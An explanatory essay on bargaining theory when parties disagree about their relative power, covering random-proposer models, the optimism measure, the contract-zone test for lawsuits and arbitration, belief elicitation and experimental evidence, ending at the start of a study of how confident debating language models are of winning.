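# Bargaining when the parties disagree about their relative power, and when negotiation stalls

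## What the parties divide, and what bargaining power means

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide a gain they can have only if they agree. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, defines a bargaining situation as one in which two or more parties have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over exactly how. Wage talks, lawsuits, coalition negotiations and peace talks are all examples. Bargaining theorists try to predict who gets how much, and whether the parties waste part of the gain before they agree. One line of work deals with parties who disagree about how strong each of them is, and who may therefore delay a deal or never reach one.

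Long negotiations are a puzzle because all the parties know that delay is expensive. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) gives the example of Princeton University, which spent more than $40 million on its legal defence against the Robertson family before the two sides settled in 2008. Strikes are the textbook case. The union and the firm could have agreed on the final wage on the first day and kept the pay and output they lost during the strike. Economists call this Hicks' paradox, after John Hicks, who put most strikes down to faulty negotiation (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020, *Why Are There Strikes?*). An old explanation is that each side overrates its own position, so no deal can satisfy them all. To check this explanation, we need to know what makes a position strong and what counts as overrating it.

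### The surplus and the cost of waiting

In Muthoo's running example, the owner of a house values it at £50,000 and a buyer would pay up to £70,000, so a sale creates a gain of £20,000, called the surplus, for them to divide. A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if they never make a deal. Here the owner would keep her house and the buyer would keep his money, so each would gain zero. Formulas usually set the surplus to 1, so a share of 0.6 for the owner means she gets £12,000 of the surplus and the price is £62,000.

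Waiting shrinks the surplus. The discount factor, written δ, is the fraction of its value that the surplus keeps when agreement is delayed by one round. With δ = 0.9, the £20,000 is worth £18,000 after one failed round and £16,200 after two. The loss may come from legal fees, lost production or impatience. Muthoo points out that if it did not matter when the parties agreed, it would not matter whether they agreed at all. The theory therefore requires some loss from delay, because without it the parties would have no reason to compromise.

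### Why it pays to make the offer

Most of the work on disagreement about power uses a model called the random-proposer game. Ali (2006), in *Waiting to settle*, sets it out for any number of parties. In each round, a lottery picks one party to propose a division of the surplus, and the others vote on it. If all of them accept, the game ends and each takes its share. If any party refuses, the lottery runs again in the next round, when the surplus is worth δ times as much. If the last round ends without agreement, everyone gets zero. Economists say that the lottery "recognises" the proposer, as the chair of a legislature recognises a member who wants to speak. A party's recognition probability, p, is the probability it assigns to being the proposer in a given round.

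The parties' behaviour can be worked out by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last round to the first. Suppose there are two parties and two rounds, a fair coin picks the proposer in each round, and δ = 0.9. In the last round the responder gains nothing by refusing, so it accepts any offer and the proposer keeps the whole surplus. Before the coin is tossed for that round, each party therefore expects half the surplus. A responder who refuses in the first round expects half of a surplus worth 0.9, which is 0.45, so it will accept only an offer of at least 0.45. The first-round proposer offers exactly that and keeps 0.55.

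The proposer's extra 0.10 equals 1 − δ, the amount lost if agreement is delayed by one more round. The proposer can keep it because the responder can't reject the offer without causing that loss. In *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003), Yildiz calls this amount a rent and shows that, in a game of this kind, a party's expected payoff is the present value of the rents it expects to collect in the rounds when it proposes.

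The general rule is short. Let V be what a party expects at the start of a round, before the lottery, and V′ what it would expect at the start of the next one. Let S′ be the sum of these next-round expectations over all the parties. The proposer has to give each of the others the discounted value of waiting, and it keeps the rest: its own value of waiting, δV′, plus a rent of 1 − δS′. A party collects that rent with probability p, so whenever a deal is possible

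V = p(1 − δS′) + δV′.

If the parties agree about the odds of the lottery, their expectations add up to the true surplus, so S′ is 1 and the equation's solution is V = p in every round. A party with a 70% chance of making each offer therefore expects 70% of the surplus. With δ = 0.9, it gets 0.73 when it proposes and 0.63 when the other party does, for a weighted average of 0.7. This is why the chance of making the offer can stand for bargaining power.

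The match between p and the expected share depends on requiring unanimity and on choosing proposers by a lottery that nobody can predict. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) examines three parties who need only a majority. A party that knows it will not propose next has little to gain by waiting, so it accepts a small share in return for its vote. The current proposer therefore gains when the order of proposers is predictable, and can keep almost the entire surplus when it is fully predictable.

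### What the probability stands for

Economists differ over how literally to take the game's random choice of who proposes, since few real negotiators draw lots for the right to speak. The literal reading suits legislatures, where members who control the agenda do shape the outcome. Critics consider the device a defect because they think the outcome should depend on what each party can contribute or do to the others, and they see the order of speaking as a procedural detail. Yildiz takes a third position in his survey. He defines a party's power at a given moment as the share of the gain it would get if the parties struck a deal right then, and he treats the probability of proposing as a way of writing that share into a game. Real-world conditions determine the share, so the probability changes when they do.

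Patience is one of those forces. A union with a large strike fund or a firm with full warehouses can hold out longer and gets more. Muthoo mentions that Margaret Thatcher had the Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before the confrontation with the miners' union. Yildiz notes that a change in a party's discount factor is mathematically equivalent to a change in the recognition process, so p can include patience without losing anything.

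Outside options are harder to translate into p, because they add power only above a threshold. Suppose the owner and the buyer of the house would settle at £60,000, and the owner then receives a fixed bid from somebody else. A bid of £59,000 changes nothing, because her threat to take it would not be credible. A bid of £63,000 raises the price to £63,000. Yildiz explicitly sets aside a case that p does not capture at all, in which a party expects to walk away and take its outside option instead of waiting for a better share of a deal.

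Bargaining power can also depend on third parties. Ali gives the examples of war and peace negotiations, where each side's position depends on the international support it expects, and merger talks, where it depends on how the market will later view each company. In all these cases power depends on future events, so the parties can easily disagree about it. Parties can also increase their power through effort. *Orchestrating Organizational Politics* (2024) studies a version of the game in which each party's effort raises its chance of proposing.

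### Why the standard theory predicts a deal on the first day

Ingolf Stahl in 1972 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1982 analysed two parties who take turns making offers in an order both know in advance. With three rounds and a discount factor δ of 0.9, backward induction starts from round three, where the proposer, A, would take everything. In round two, B must therefore offer A 0.9 and can keep 0.1. In round one, A needs to offer B only 0.09, the discounted value of that 0.1, so B accepts immediately and A keeps 0.91.

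Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, removed the last round, so the parties can't reason backward from it, but the game still has a solution. If the proposer's share is x, a responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth δx today. The proposer must therefore offer δx, so x = 1 − δx. That gives x = 1/(1 + δ), or about 0.53 when δ is 0.9. Again the parties agree in the first round. Rubinstein also looked at parties who pay a fixed cost for each round instead of discounting. If the party that moves first has the lower cost, it takes the entire pie, however small the difference in costs.

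The parties agree immediately in all of these games, for the same reason. They have the same estimates of what each would get by waiting, and those amounts add up to at most δ. Since δ is less than 1, agreeing today leaves a surplus that would be lost by waiting, and the proposer can keep it. The random-proposer game gives the same result when the parties agree on the odds of who proposes.

So a theorist who wants to explain delay has to drop one of the assumptions. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) drops the assumption that the parties always know which round they are in. A responder who cannot tell whether the final round has come may reasonably refuse a poor offer in that round. The proposer sometimes risks a poor offer anyway, so the parties sometimes fail to agree when they could have. Yildiz and Ali still assume that the parties reason soundly, but let them disagree about the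 odds.

### Priors, and what it takes to disagree openly

A party's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it sees any evidence. Most economic theory assumes a common prior, meaning that the parties start from the same probabilities and differ only in the information they have received since. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

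Suppose a seller and a buyer share a prior, and they tell each other that she gives an event a 70% probability and he gives it 40%. The buyer can't dismiss her figure, because he would have arrived at 70% himself if he had seen only what she saw. He therefore learns something about her evidence from her figure, and she learns about his in the same way. Both revise their figures and announce them again, and they continue until the figures match. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies several conditions that the proof needs but Aumann's statement of it doesn't mention. For example, it must be common knowledge between the two people what their shared prior is and that each updates on it in the standard way.

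Under its conditions, the theorem also implies that if two parties openly hold incompatible views about who will have more bargaining power, and neither changes its view after hearing the other's, they did not start from the same prior. The negotiators in these models disagree in this way, so Yildiz and Ali drop the common prior and keep the beliefs common knowledge. Economists still dispute whether this step is legitimate. Aumann saw that his result could count as evidence against the common prior, since people who respect each other do, in words that Yildiz quotes, "disagree heartily about subjective probabilities".

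Private information, by contrast, is a fact that one party knows about its own position and the others do not. A firm may know that its order book is empty while the union can only guess. If the firm opens its books, the union revises its estimate and the disagreement ends. Parties with differing priors can disagree even when they have the same information. Yildiz imagines Ehud Barak and Yasser Arafat forming different opinions, without any private information, about how a terrorist attack would shift American public sentiment on the Middle East. Observers will often find it hard to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, as Chun and colleagues warn in the case of strikes.

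### Measuring the group's optimism

When the parties can disagree about who will make the offer, optimism, y, measures how far their beliefs conflict. It is the sum of the recognition probabilities that the parties assign to themselves, minus 1. Only one party can propose in a given round, so if their beliefs are compatible, these probabilities add up to 1 and y is zero. If y is positive, at least one party overestimates its chances. y is largest when every party is certain that it will make the offer, and it then equals the number of parties minus 1.

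Suppose A gives itself a probability of 0.50, B gives itself 0.45 and C gives itself 0.40. The sum is 1.35 and y is 0.35. Each party also has a view of the other two, and its three probabilities must add up to 1:

| Whose view | Chance for A | Chance for B | Chance for C | How far the other two overrate themselves, in this view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35 |
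| B | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 |

A considers itself realistic. It thinks B's chance is 0.30 where B claims 0.45, and C's chance is 0.20 where C claims 0.40, so it thinks the others are too optimistic by 0.35 in total. B and C arrive at the same total, because each party compares what the others claim with what it thinks is left for them. For A, these are 0.85 and 1 − 0.50, and the difference is always the sum of all the claims minus 1. How A splits the remaining 0.50 between B and C doesn't affect this total, and Ali points out that it doesn't affect the outcome of the game either. The parties can therefore agree on how optimistic the group is while each believes that only the others are too optimistic.

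The value of y does not depend on the true odds. Yildiz deliberately chose a relative measure because negotiators act on what they believe, and an objective probability that none of them holds would not affect their decisions. So y cannot be used to tell who is mistaken. A's figures in the table might be exactly right, with all of the error in B's and C's, or all three might be somewhat off.

In the last round the proposer takes the whole surplus, so before the lottery each party expects a share equal to its own p. In the example these expectations add up to 1.35, although the surplus is 1. Ali calls the sum of the parties' expectations the perceived pie, S. A large enough S can prevent a deal in the previous round, but Yildiz proved that two parties who stay optimistic for long enough will settle immediately.

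## Testing whether any deal is acceptable today

A party accepts an offer only if it is worth at least what the party expects to get by refusing. Parties A, B and C expect 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 of the surplus if they wait for the last round. With δ = 0.9, those shares are worth 0.45, 0.405 and 0.36 today. They add up to 1.215, which is more than the total surplus of 1, so no division can satisfy all three. If δ were 0.7, the same expectations would add up to 0.945 today, so a deal would be possible with 0.055 left over.

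The same test works for any number of parties, as long as each of them can veto a deal. Let d be the disagreement payoff that a party expects, by its own estimate and on the same scale as the surplus. The contract zone is the set of divisions that give every party at least its own d. It is empty if

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ > 1.

Whether a deal is possible today depends only on the total of what the parties expect to get. One party who expects far too much can make a deal impossible, and so can several parties who each expect a little too much.

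### The lawsuit version

Economists have applied the test most often to lawsuits, because a court will impose an outcome if the parties can't agree on one. Suppose a plaintiff claims an amount J and will win all of it or nothing. The plaintiff puts the chance of winning at p₁, and the defendant puts the chance of the same event at p₂. (These are probabilities of a verdict, not recognition probabilities.) A trial would cost them c₁ and c₂, each side pays its own costs, and neither minds risk. The plaintiff expects p₁J − c₁ from a trial and won't settle for less. The defendant expects to lose p₂J + c₂ and won't pay more. The contract zone is empty if the plaintiff's minimum is above the defendant's maximum, which happens when

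p₁ − p₂ > (c₁ + c₂)/J.

The right side is the total cost of a trial as a fraction of the claim. The left side, p₁ − p₂, is the optimism y. The plaintiff puts its chance of winning at p₁ and the defendant puts its own at 1 − p₂, and subtracting 1 from the sum gives p₁ − p₂.

Take a claim of $100,000, with the plaintiff's estimate at 70% and the defendant's at 40%. Whether they can settle depends on what a trial would cost:

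| Trial cost for each side | Least the plaintiff accepts | Most the defendant pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $65,000 | $45,000 | No deal, $20,000 apart |
| $10,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | No deal, $10,000 apart |
| $15,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 | One possible price |
| $20,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | Any price from $50,000 to $60,000 |

A deal becomes possible once the two costs add up to $30,000, because that is what the 30-point difference between the estimates is worth on a $100,000 claim. It doesn't matter which side bears the costs.

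When a trial costs each party $10,000, they go to trial even though, whatever the verdict, some settlement would have left both better off. If the plaintiff is going to win, they could settle for $100,000 and each save $10,000. If the plaintiff is going to lose, the plaintiff could drop the case and each would save the same amount. But they have to agree on one figure before they know the verdict, and no figure is acceptable to both. Yildiz points out that a trial is the best plan available to them given their beliefs. An outsider who put the plaintiff's chances at 55% would say they were wasting $20,000 in total.

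### From strikes to courts

In *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*, Farber and Katz (1979) take Hicks's remark about faulty negotiation to mean that the threat of a strike creates a contract zone, in which the parties should usually be able to settle. In the early 1970s, William Landes, Richard Posner and J.P. Gould applied similar reasoning to courts and allowed the two sides to estimate the plaintiff's chances differently. Klerman and Lee (2025) call the resulting inequality the Landes–Posner–Gould condition in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*.

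Steven Shavell used a model of this kind in 1982 to study who should pay the legal costs. In the example, each side pays its own, as is normal in the United States. Under the English rule, the loser pays for both. With costs of $10,000 each, the plaintiff would expect to gain 0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $20,000, or $64,000, and the defendant would expect to lose 0.4 × $120,000, or $48,000. The gap between these figures is $16,000, up from $10,000 when each side pays its own costs, because each side thinks the other will probably have to pay for both. Their combined costs would have to reach almost $43,000 for a deal to be possible under the English rule.

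Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, uses the inequality to argue that generative AI will send more disputes to trial. If lawyers can prepare a case more cheaply, the parties save less by settling. Suppose the plaintiff thinks she has a 55% chance of winning $100,000, and the defendant thinks she has a 40% chance. If a trial would cost each side $10,000, they can settle for anything from $45,000 to $50,000. If AI halves those costs, the plaintiff will accept no less than $50,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $45,000. Thompson holds the estimates fixed, but notes that AI may also help people predict verdicts. If both sides trusted the same forecast, p₁ − p₂ would shrink and they might settle even when a trial is cheap.

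The relevant cost is how much more a trial costs than a settlement, because negotiating a settlement also takes money. George Priest and Benjamin Klein, who built on the condition in 1984, put this difference at a third of the claim, because American lawyers who work for a share of the winnings usually take a third. Klerman and Lee object that the client pays that share whether or not the case settles, so it isn't an extra cost of going to trial.

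### How risk aversion widens the contract zone

Many people would accept less than they expect to get on average to avoid a gamble. Suppose the plaintiff would give up $6,000 to avoid the risk of leaving court with nothing, and the defendant would pay $6,000 extra to avoid the risk of losing the full claim. With trial costs of $10,000 each, the plaintiff's minimum falls to $54,000 and the defendant's maximum rises to $56,000. They can now settle, although neither has changed its estimate.

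Farber and Katz worked out the size of this effect for arbitration, in which an outsider sets the terms of a labour contract if the union and the employer can't agree. They assumed that arbitration itself costs nothing, so the parties' only reason to settle is to avoid risk. Let mₐ be the share that party a expects the arbitrator to give it, and m_b the share that party b expects a to get. Each party also has a variance σ², which measures how unsure it is of the award, and a coefficient r, which measures how much it dislikes risk. In their model a party gives up rσ²/2 to avoid the gamble, so the width of the contract zone is

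(m_b − mₐ) + (rₐσₐ² + r_bσ_b²)/2.

If both parties expect party a to get half, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and r is 2 for each, then each will give up 0.04, so the contract zone runs from 0.46 to 0.54. Optimism makes the first term negative, and here its magnitude would have to exceed 0.08 to rule out a deal.

As the parties learn how arbitrators decide, their expectations of the award should converge. If they had been optimistic, this widens the range of deals both would accept. But they also become more certain of the award, which narrows that range. If they could predict the award exactly, they would have nothing to gain by settling on any other terms.

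This effect requires the parties, taken together, to be risk-averse, and Farber and Katz had almost no evidence on whether negotiators are. In *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, Kong, Silveira and Tang have since estimated risk attitudes from wage disputes between New Jersey's local governments and their police and fire unions. They assumed that the employers were risk-neutral and found that the unions were risk-averse. If the two parties have the same expectations, a contract zone exists when one is risk-averse and the other is risk-neutral.

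### Which disputes reach trial

Priest and Klein famously argued that if parties go to trial when their estimates are too far apart, the cases that reach a courtroom are not a random sample of disputes. In their model, the parties make random errors but are not biased towards their own side. For example, suppose accidents are arranged along a line by how careless the defendant was, and the plaintiff wins if the case lies at or beyond the point set by the legal standard. Both parties know the standard, but each can only estimate where the case lies.

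Klerman and Lee illustrate the model with two disputes, measuring distance in standard deviations of the parties' errors. In the first, the plaintiff thinks the case lies on the standard and the defendant thinks it falls one standard deviation short, so they estimate the plaintiff's chances at 50% and 16%. In the second, the plaintiff thinks the case falls two standard deviations short and the defendant thinks three, so their estimates are 2.2% and 0.1%. The parties disagree equally about the facts in both disputes, but their probability estimates differ by 34 points in the first and about 2 points in the second. If a trial costs 20% of the claim, only the first case goes to trial. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the tried cases lie closer to the standard, and plaintiffs should win about half of them if both sides have the same amount at stake.

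There is good evidence that tried cases differ from settled ones. In a study that Klerman and Lee single out, David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review the files of settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Priest and Klein's prediction that plaintiffs win 50% of tried cases has less support. Nearly all studies find some other rate, though few can test the prediction properly, because it applies only when the parties' estimates are very accurate. Priest and Klein thought real litigation came close to this condition, because only about 1% of American cases reached trial and they assumed the rest settled. But judges dispose of many cases without a trial, and a better estimate of the settlement rate is two-thirds.

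Chang and Hubbard tested the model on about half a million observations from Taiwan and reported "strongly suggestive evidence" in its favour. But Gelbach (2016) showed that data can reject the Landes–Posner–Gould condition only in limited circumstances, so a good fit is weak support for it.

Priest and Klein also assumed that parties settle whenever the contract zone is not empty. Klerman and Lee consider this much less obvious than the claim that parties go to trial when it is empty. Parties who hide their limits, hoping for a better price, may miss a deal that both would have accepted. The inequality can therefore show that a deal is impossible, but not that the parties will reach one.

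### Uncertainty and settlement in American courts

Researchers can rarely observe what litigants believe, so Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, estimated how uncertain each case looked from the court record. They collected 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 American states and trained a statistical model on the earliest 80%. At each filing, the model uses only the record so far to estimate the chances that the plaintiff will win, lose or settle. On the later cases, the outcome it rated most likely was correct for 61% of documents, compared with 45% for always guessing a settlement. A case counts as uncertain if the model spreads its probability evenly over the three outcomes.

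About a quarter of the most predictable documents came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty, then fell to about a third for the most uncertain documents. That fall fits the inequality, because litigants have more room to disagree when the outcome is open. But parties with little to disagree about should settle easily, so the inequality doesn't account for the low rate among the most predictable documents. Lera and colleagues suggest that in many clear cases the parties never really bargain, because a defendant who is sure to lose may not contest the claim, and a judge may dismiss a hopeless one.

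Part of the pattern comes from the study's measure of uncertainty. Settlement is one of the three outcomes, so a maximally uncertain forecast gives it a probability of one-third by definition, while most forecasts that are close to certain predict a win or a loss. More importantly, two parties can be uncertain without disagreeing. If both regard a case as a coin toss, p₁ − p₂ is zero and they have good reason to settle. The study's results are consistent with the inequality but can't confirm it without data on what each side believed.

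### The objection from arbitration

Evidence from labour disputes poses a more serious challenge. In conventional arbitration the arbitrator can set any wage, whereas in final-offer arbitration the arbitrator must choose either the union's last offer or the employer's. Studies had found that parties settle much more often under the final-offer system, and Bazerman and Farber (1987) asked in *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* whether optimism could explain the difference.

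Bazerman and Farber calculated how wide the contract zone would be under conventional and final-offer arbitration if the parties had identical expectations. This width is how much optimism the parties can have before a deal becomes impossible. If they are equally optimistic under both systems, and optimism is the main cause of disputes, the zone should be wider under final-offer arbitration, where they settle more often. Using a model of how professional arbitrators had decided a set of hypothetical cases, Bazerman and Farber found that it was narrower unless the parties were nearly indifferent to risk. With intermediate parameter values, the zone covered 1.8 percentage points of wage increase under conventional arbitration and 0.7 under final-offer arbitration. They accepted that optimism can cause disputes but concluded that it can't be the whole explanation.

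One of their alternative explanations is that negotiators fear the arbitrator will hold their concessions against them. If a union plans to ask the arbitrator for 10%, it may not want to offer to settle for 8% beforehand. This fear should matter more under conventional arbitration, where, by their calculations, the best offers for the two sides to submit are about five times as far apart as under final-offer arbitration. Kong and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction in New Jersey, which made conventional arbitration the default in 1996. After the change, the gap between the two sides' offers was more than twice what they estimated it would have been under the final-offer system.

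Laboratory experiments have since cast doubt on the objection's premise. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) had people bargain under conventional and final-offer arbitration, keeping the arbitrator's preferred awards equally uncertain in both. Disputes were at least as common under final-offer arbitration. They were also rarer when the conventional award was less predictable, as Farber and Katz's formula implies for risk-averse parties. In the published version, Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) also report fewer disputes when disputes cost more.

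*An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) describes a line of experiments, most of them with bargainers who had the same information, that found fewer disputes under conventional arbitration than under final-offer arbitration. Dickinson found that optimism drives the two sides' final offers apart under final-offer arbitration and leads to more disputes. The laboratory results therefore agree with the contract zones that Bazerman and Farber calculated. It is still unclear why real final-offer systems have higher settlement rates. The parties may fear conceding too early, or the places that use each system may differ in some other way.

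### Why the test cannot give a settlement date

Yildiz cites a study by Yasutora Watanabe of malpractice cases in which the parties took 1.7 years on average to settle. Under the contract-zone test, the parties go to court if the zone is empty and settle at once if it is not, so the test cannot explain these delays. Litigants can also refuse an offer today and settle later. A plaintiff who turns down $50,000 may expect the defendant to offer $60,000 after the next hearing, and that possible offer is part of the plaintiff's expected payoff from refusing. To calculate the disagreement payoff, we would first need to know when the parties would settle later and on what terms.

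## Measuring how far the parties' beliefs diverge

The contract-zone test needs an estimate from each party, and negotiators have good reasons to hide their real estimates. A plaintiff who tells the defendant that she has a 90% chance of winning may believe it, or she may want a larger offer. To calculate optimism, a mediator or researcher has to find out what each side privately believes.

The basic way to measure the divergence is to ask each party privately, before anyone makes an offer, for its chance of prevailing or the share it expects, then add the answers and subtract 1. Each step can produce a misleading number.

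### Asking every party the same question

Suppose a mediator asks each side in a lawsuit how likely it is to win. The plaintiff counts any award above $50,000 as a win, and the defendant counts any award below $80,000. If both are certain the court will award $60,000, each will answer 100%. The mediator will calculate that y is 1, the maximum for two parties, even though they agree completely. The mediator can avoid this problem by asking both sides about the same event, such as the court awarding more than $50,000.

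When the award could be any amount, it is better to ask each side for the average award it expects. If the plaintiff expects m₁, the defendant expects m₂ and the claim is J, then

y = (m₁ − m₂)/J.

The measure y is the earlier p₁ − p₂, with the average awards the parties expect, as fractions of the claim, in place of probabilities. If the parties expect $60,000 and $45,000 on a claim of $100,000, y is 0.15.

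In many negotiations, no court or arbitrator will decide the outcome if the parties fail to agree. A mediator can still ask a union and a firm what share of the surplus each expects to get if it refuses today's terms, and how long it thinks that will take. Whether a deal is possible today depends on the sum of the two shares, each discounted for the wait. These answers are harder to interpret than a forecast of a verdict. A union that expects 60% of the surplus may be counting on its strike fund, public sympathy or the firm giving in, and the mediator has to ask about each to learn which one the firm disputes.

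The contract zone depends on the least that a party would accept, but that figure reflects her attitude to risk as well as her beliefs. A plaintiff who expects a trial to yield $60,000 on average, and would give up $6,000 to avoid the gamble, would settle for $54,000. A mediator who took $54,000 as the plaintiff's forecast would underestimate how much the parties disagree.

### When to ask, and how precise the answers must be

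Offers can change the beliefs being measured. A defendant who offers $50,000 reveals something about his own forecast, and the plaintiff may revise hers in response. Asking the parties for their forecasts before the first offer avoids this, but they shouldn't be asked too early, because their beliefs also change as they prepare.

Small errors matter most when the parties lose little by waiting. Suppose two parties have one more round after this one, and the shares they expect from it add up to 1 + y. A deal is possible today only if δ(1 + y) ≤ 1. With δ = 0.9, the largest y that allows a deal is 0.11. If both parties round their chances to the nearest ten percentage points, each answer can be off by five points and the total by ten, which is almost the whole margin. With five parties, rounding alone could move the total by 25 points. The same errors would matter less in a lawsuit where the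 trial costs add up to 30% of the claim. A mediator can ask for a range instead of a single figure and run the test at both ends. If a deal is possible at both, the mediator doesn't need a more precise answer.

It also helps to ask each party to predict the other's answer. If the plaintiff's figure would surprise the defendant, the two haven't yet disagreed openly, and the defendant may change his mind when he hears it. If each side predicts the other's answer correctly and sticks to its own, the dispute is much closer to the kind Yildiz and Ali model.

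### Separating belief from posture

Privacy removes the most obvious reason to exaggerate, but others remain. A lawyer may want her client to think the case is going well, and an executive may already have told the board that the company will win. Either may also suspect that the mediator will pass the answer on.

Researchers often deal with this by paying for accuracy. One common method uses a score that Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Let q be the probability that a party states, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The party receives a prize multiplied by 1 − (x − q)². If it really believes the probability is p, it expects to receive this fraction of the prize:

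1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

A party's expected payoff is highest when the probability they report, q, equals the probability they believe, p. Any other answer lowers it by (q − p)² of the prize. A plaintiff who believes she has a 60% chance of winning expects 0.76 of the prize if she reports 60% and 0.67 if she reports 90%.

That difference has to outweigh whatever she might gain by exaggerating. If she thinks her answer could raise a settlement by thousands of dollars, a $10 prize won't make her honest. The prize also gives her a reason to hedge. She will be worse off if she loses the case, so she may understate her chances in order to collect more of the prize if that happens.

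A more basic difficulty is that a researcher can't score the parties' forecasts without knowing whether the event happened, and when the parties settle there is no verdict. In a real dispute, the researcher could ask them to forecast something that will be decided anyway, such as a judge's ruling on a preliminary motion. In a laboratory, the researcher can fix the verdict in advance.

### The Texas accident experiment

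Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein review a series of experiments that used this second solution in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). They and their colleagues took a real case from Texas, in which an injured motorcyclist sued the driver who had hit him, seeking $100,000. They gave the file to a Texas judge, who set an award of $30,560. Then they randomly assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant, and gave both sides the same 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps.

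Before negotiating, each person privately guessed the judge's award and earned a $1 bonus if the guess was within $5,000. Each also wrote down what a neutral outsider would consider a fair settlement. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 in real money. Court costs built up as they talked. If they ran out of time, each side's costs reached $25,000 and the judge's award decided the payment.

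In the first study, the plaintiffs on average guessed an award $14,527 higher than the defendants did, and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Neither side had private information about the accident or the judge, so the gap must have come from how people read the same file. When Babcock and Loewenstein's team asked participants to rate the arguments in the case, each side found those in its own favour more convincing. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle.

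This correlation could have had another cause. Stubborn people, for example, might both make extreme guesses and refuse to compromise. In a second study, the researchers therefore changed when people learned which side they were on:

| When people learned their role | Average gap between the two sides' guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the case | $18,555 | 28% |
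| After reading the case | $6,936 | 6% |

Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so the timing must have caused the difference in settlement rates. Reading the file as a plaintiff or a defendant pushed the forecasts apart and made agreement less likely. This is the most direct evidence that biased forecasts can make a negotiation fail.

The size of the gap fits the contract-zone test less well. A gap of $18,555 on a claim of $100,000 is a y of about 0.19, while failing to settle cost the two sides $50,000 together, or 0.5 of the claim. The average pair therefore had plenty of room for a deal at the start. Some pairs were much further apart than the average. The costs also built up gradually, so a pair that held out until the last few minutes had already lost most of what it could have saved by settling, and an ordinary gap could then be enough to block a deal.

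Babcock and Loewenstein add another explanation, that people dislike settling for less than they consider fair, even when they expect to do worse in court. If each side also thinks its own idea of fairness is impartial, it will see the other's demands as an attempt to exploit it. Learning their roles late probably also made people's ideas of fairness more similar, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from closer forecasts.

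The $1 bonus is also an imperfect way to measure what people expected. It rewards guessing the most likely narrow range of awards, but the contract-zone test requires the average award each person expected. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance of no award and otherwise expects anything from $50,000 to $100,000 with equal probability. The average is $45,000, but the best way to win the bonus is to guess close to zero. This makes the dollar figures harder to interpret, but it can't explain why the two sides differed, since both had the same bonus.

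In the theory Yildiz and Ali work in, negotiators start from different priors and then reason correctly, whereas participants in the Texas experiment were alike on average until they were randomly assigned roles, and then read the evidence with a bias. The contract-zone test works equally well for both kinds of disagreement because it uses only the parties' final expectations. The difference matters more when new evidence arrives, because biased parties may not move towards each other as they learn.

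### Teachers' unions and trial lawyers

Babcock and Loewenstein, working with Xianghong Wang, surveyed union and school-board presidents in Pennsylvania to test whether experienced negotiators' beliefs diverge as students' do in the laboratory. Teachers' pay talks there rely heavily on comparisons with similar school districts, so the researchers asked both presidents which districts were comparable to their own. The two sides named about the same number of districts, but the average salary in those on the unions' lists was about $700 higher. Teachers were about 49% more likely to strike in a district where the union's list averaged $1,000 more than the board's than in one where the lists had the same average.

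This result shows that the laboratory pattern extends to professionals with real money at stake, but the evidence is weaker. The gap wasn't randomly assigned, and a history of bad relations could lead both to strikes and to self-serving lists. Each side would also present a list of comparable districts in negotiations, so the presidents may have been repeating their bargaining positions. The survey measured which districts they considered suitable comparisons, not what pay settlement they expected.

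Researchers have compared lawyers' forecasts with the results of their cases. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers with a case set for trial to name the minimum outcome they would consider a success and state how confident they were of achieving it. When the cases ended, 44% of the lawyers had fallen short of their minimum. Their confidence predicted their results poorly, and on average they were overconfident. Lawyers with many years of experience were no better at matching their stated confidence to their actual rate of success.

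A mediator therefore can't simply trust the more experienced lawyer. But the study doesn't give a value for y, because it didn't question both sides of the same case and each lawyer chose a different goal. Its sample may also exaggerate how biased lawyers are in general. If disputes tend to go to trial when both sides have overestimated their chances, as Priest and Klein argued, lawyers preparing for trial would look overconfident even if lawyers as a whole made only random errors. The Texas experiment avoids this problem because it includes every pair, whether or not they settled.

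### How confident AI models are of winning

Researchers have started asking similar questions about AI agents, language models that act on their own towards a goal. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) organised 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. In each debate, both models gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one they privately estimated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. They wrote their opening speeches at the same time, so they gave their first estimates before seeing any of their opponent's arguments.

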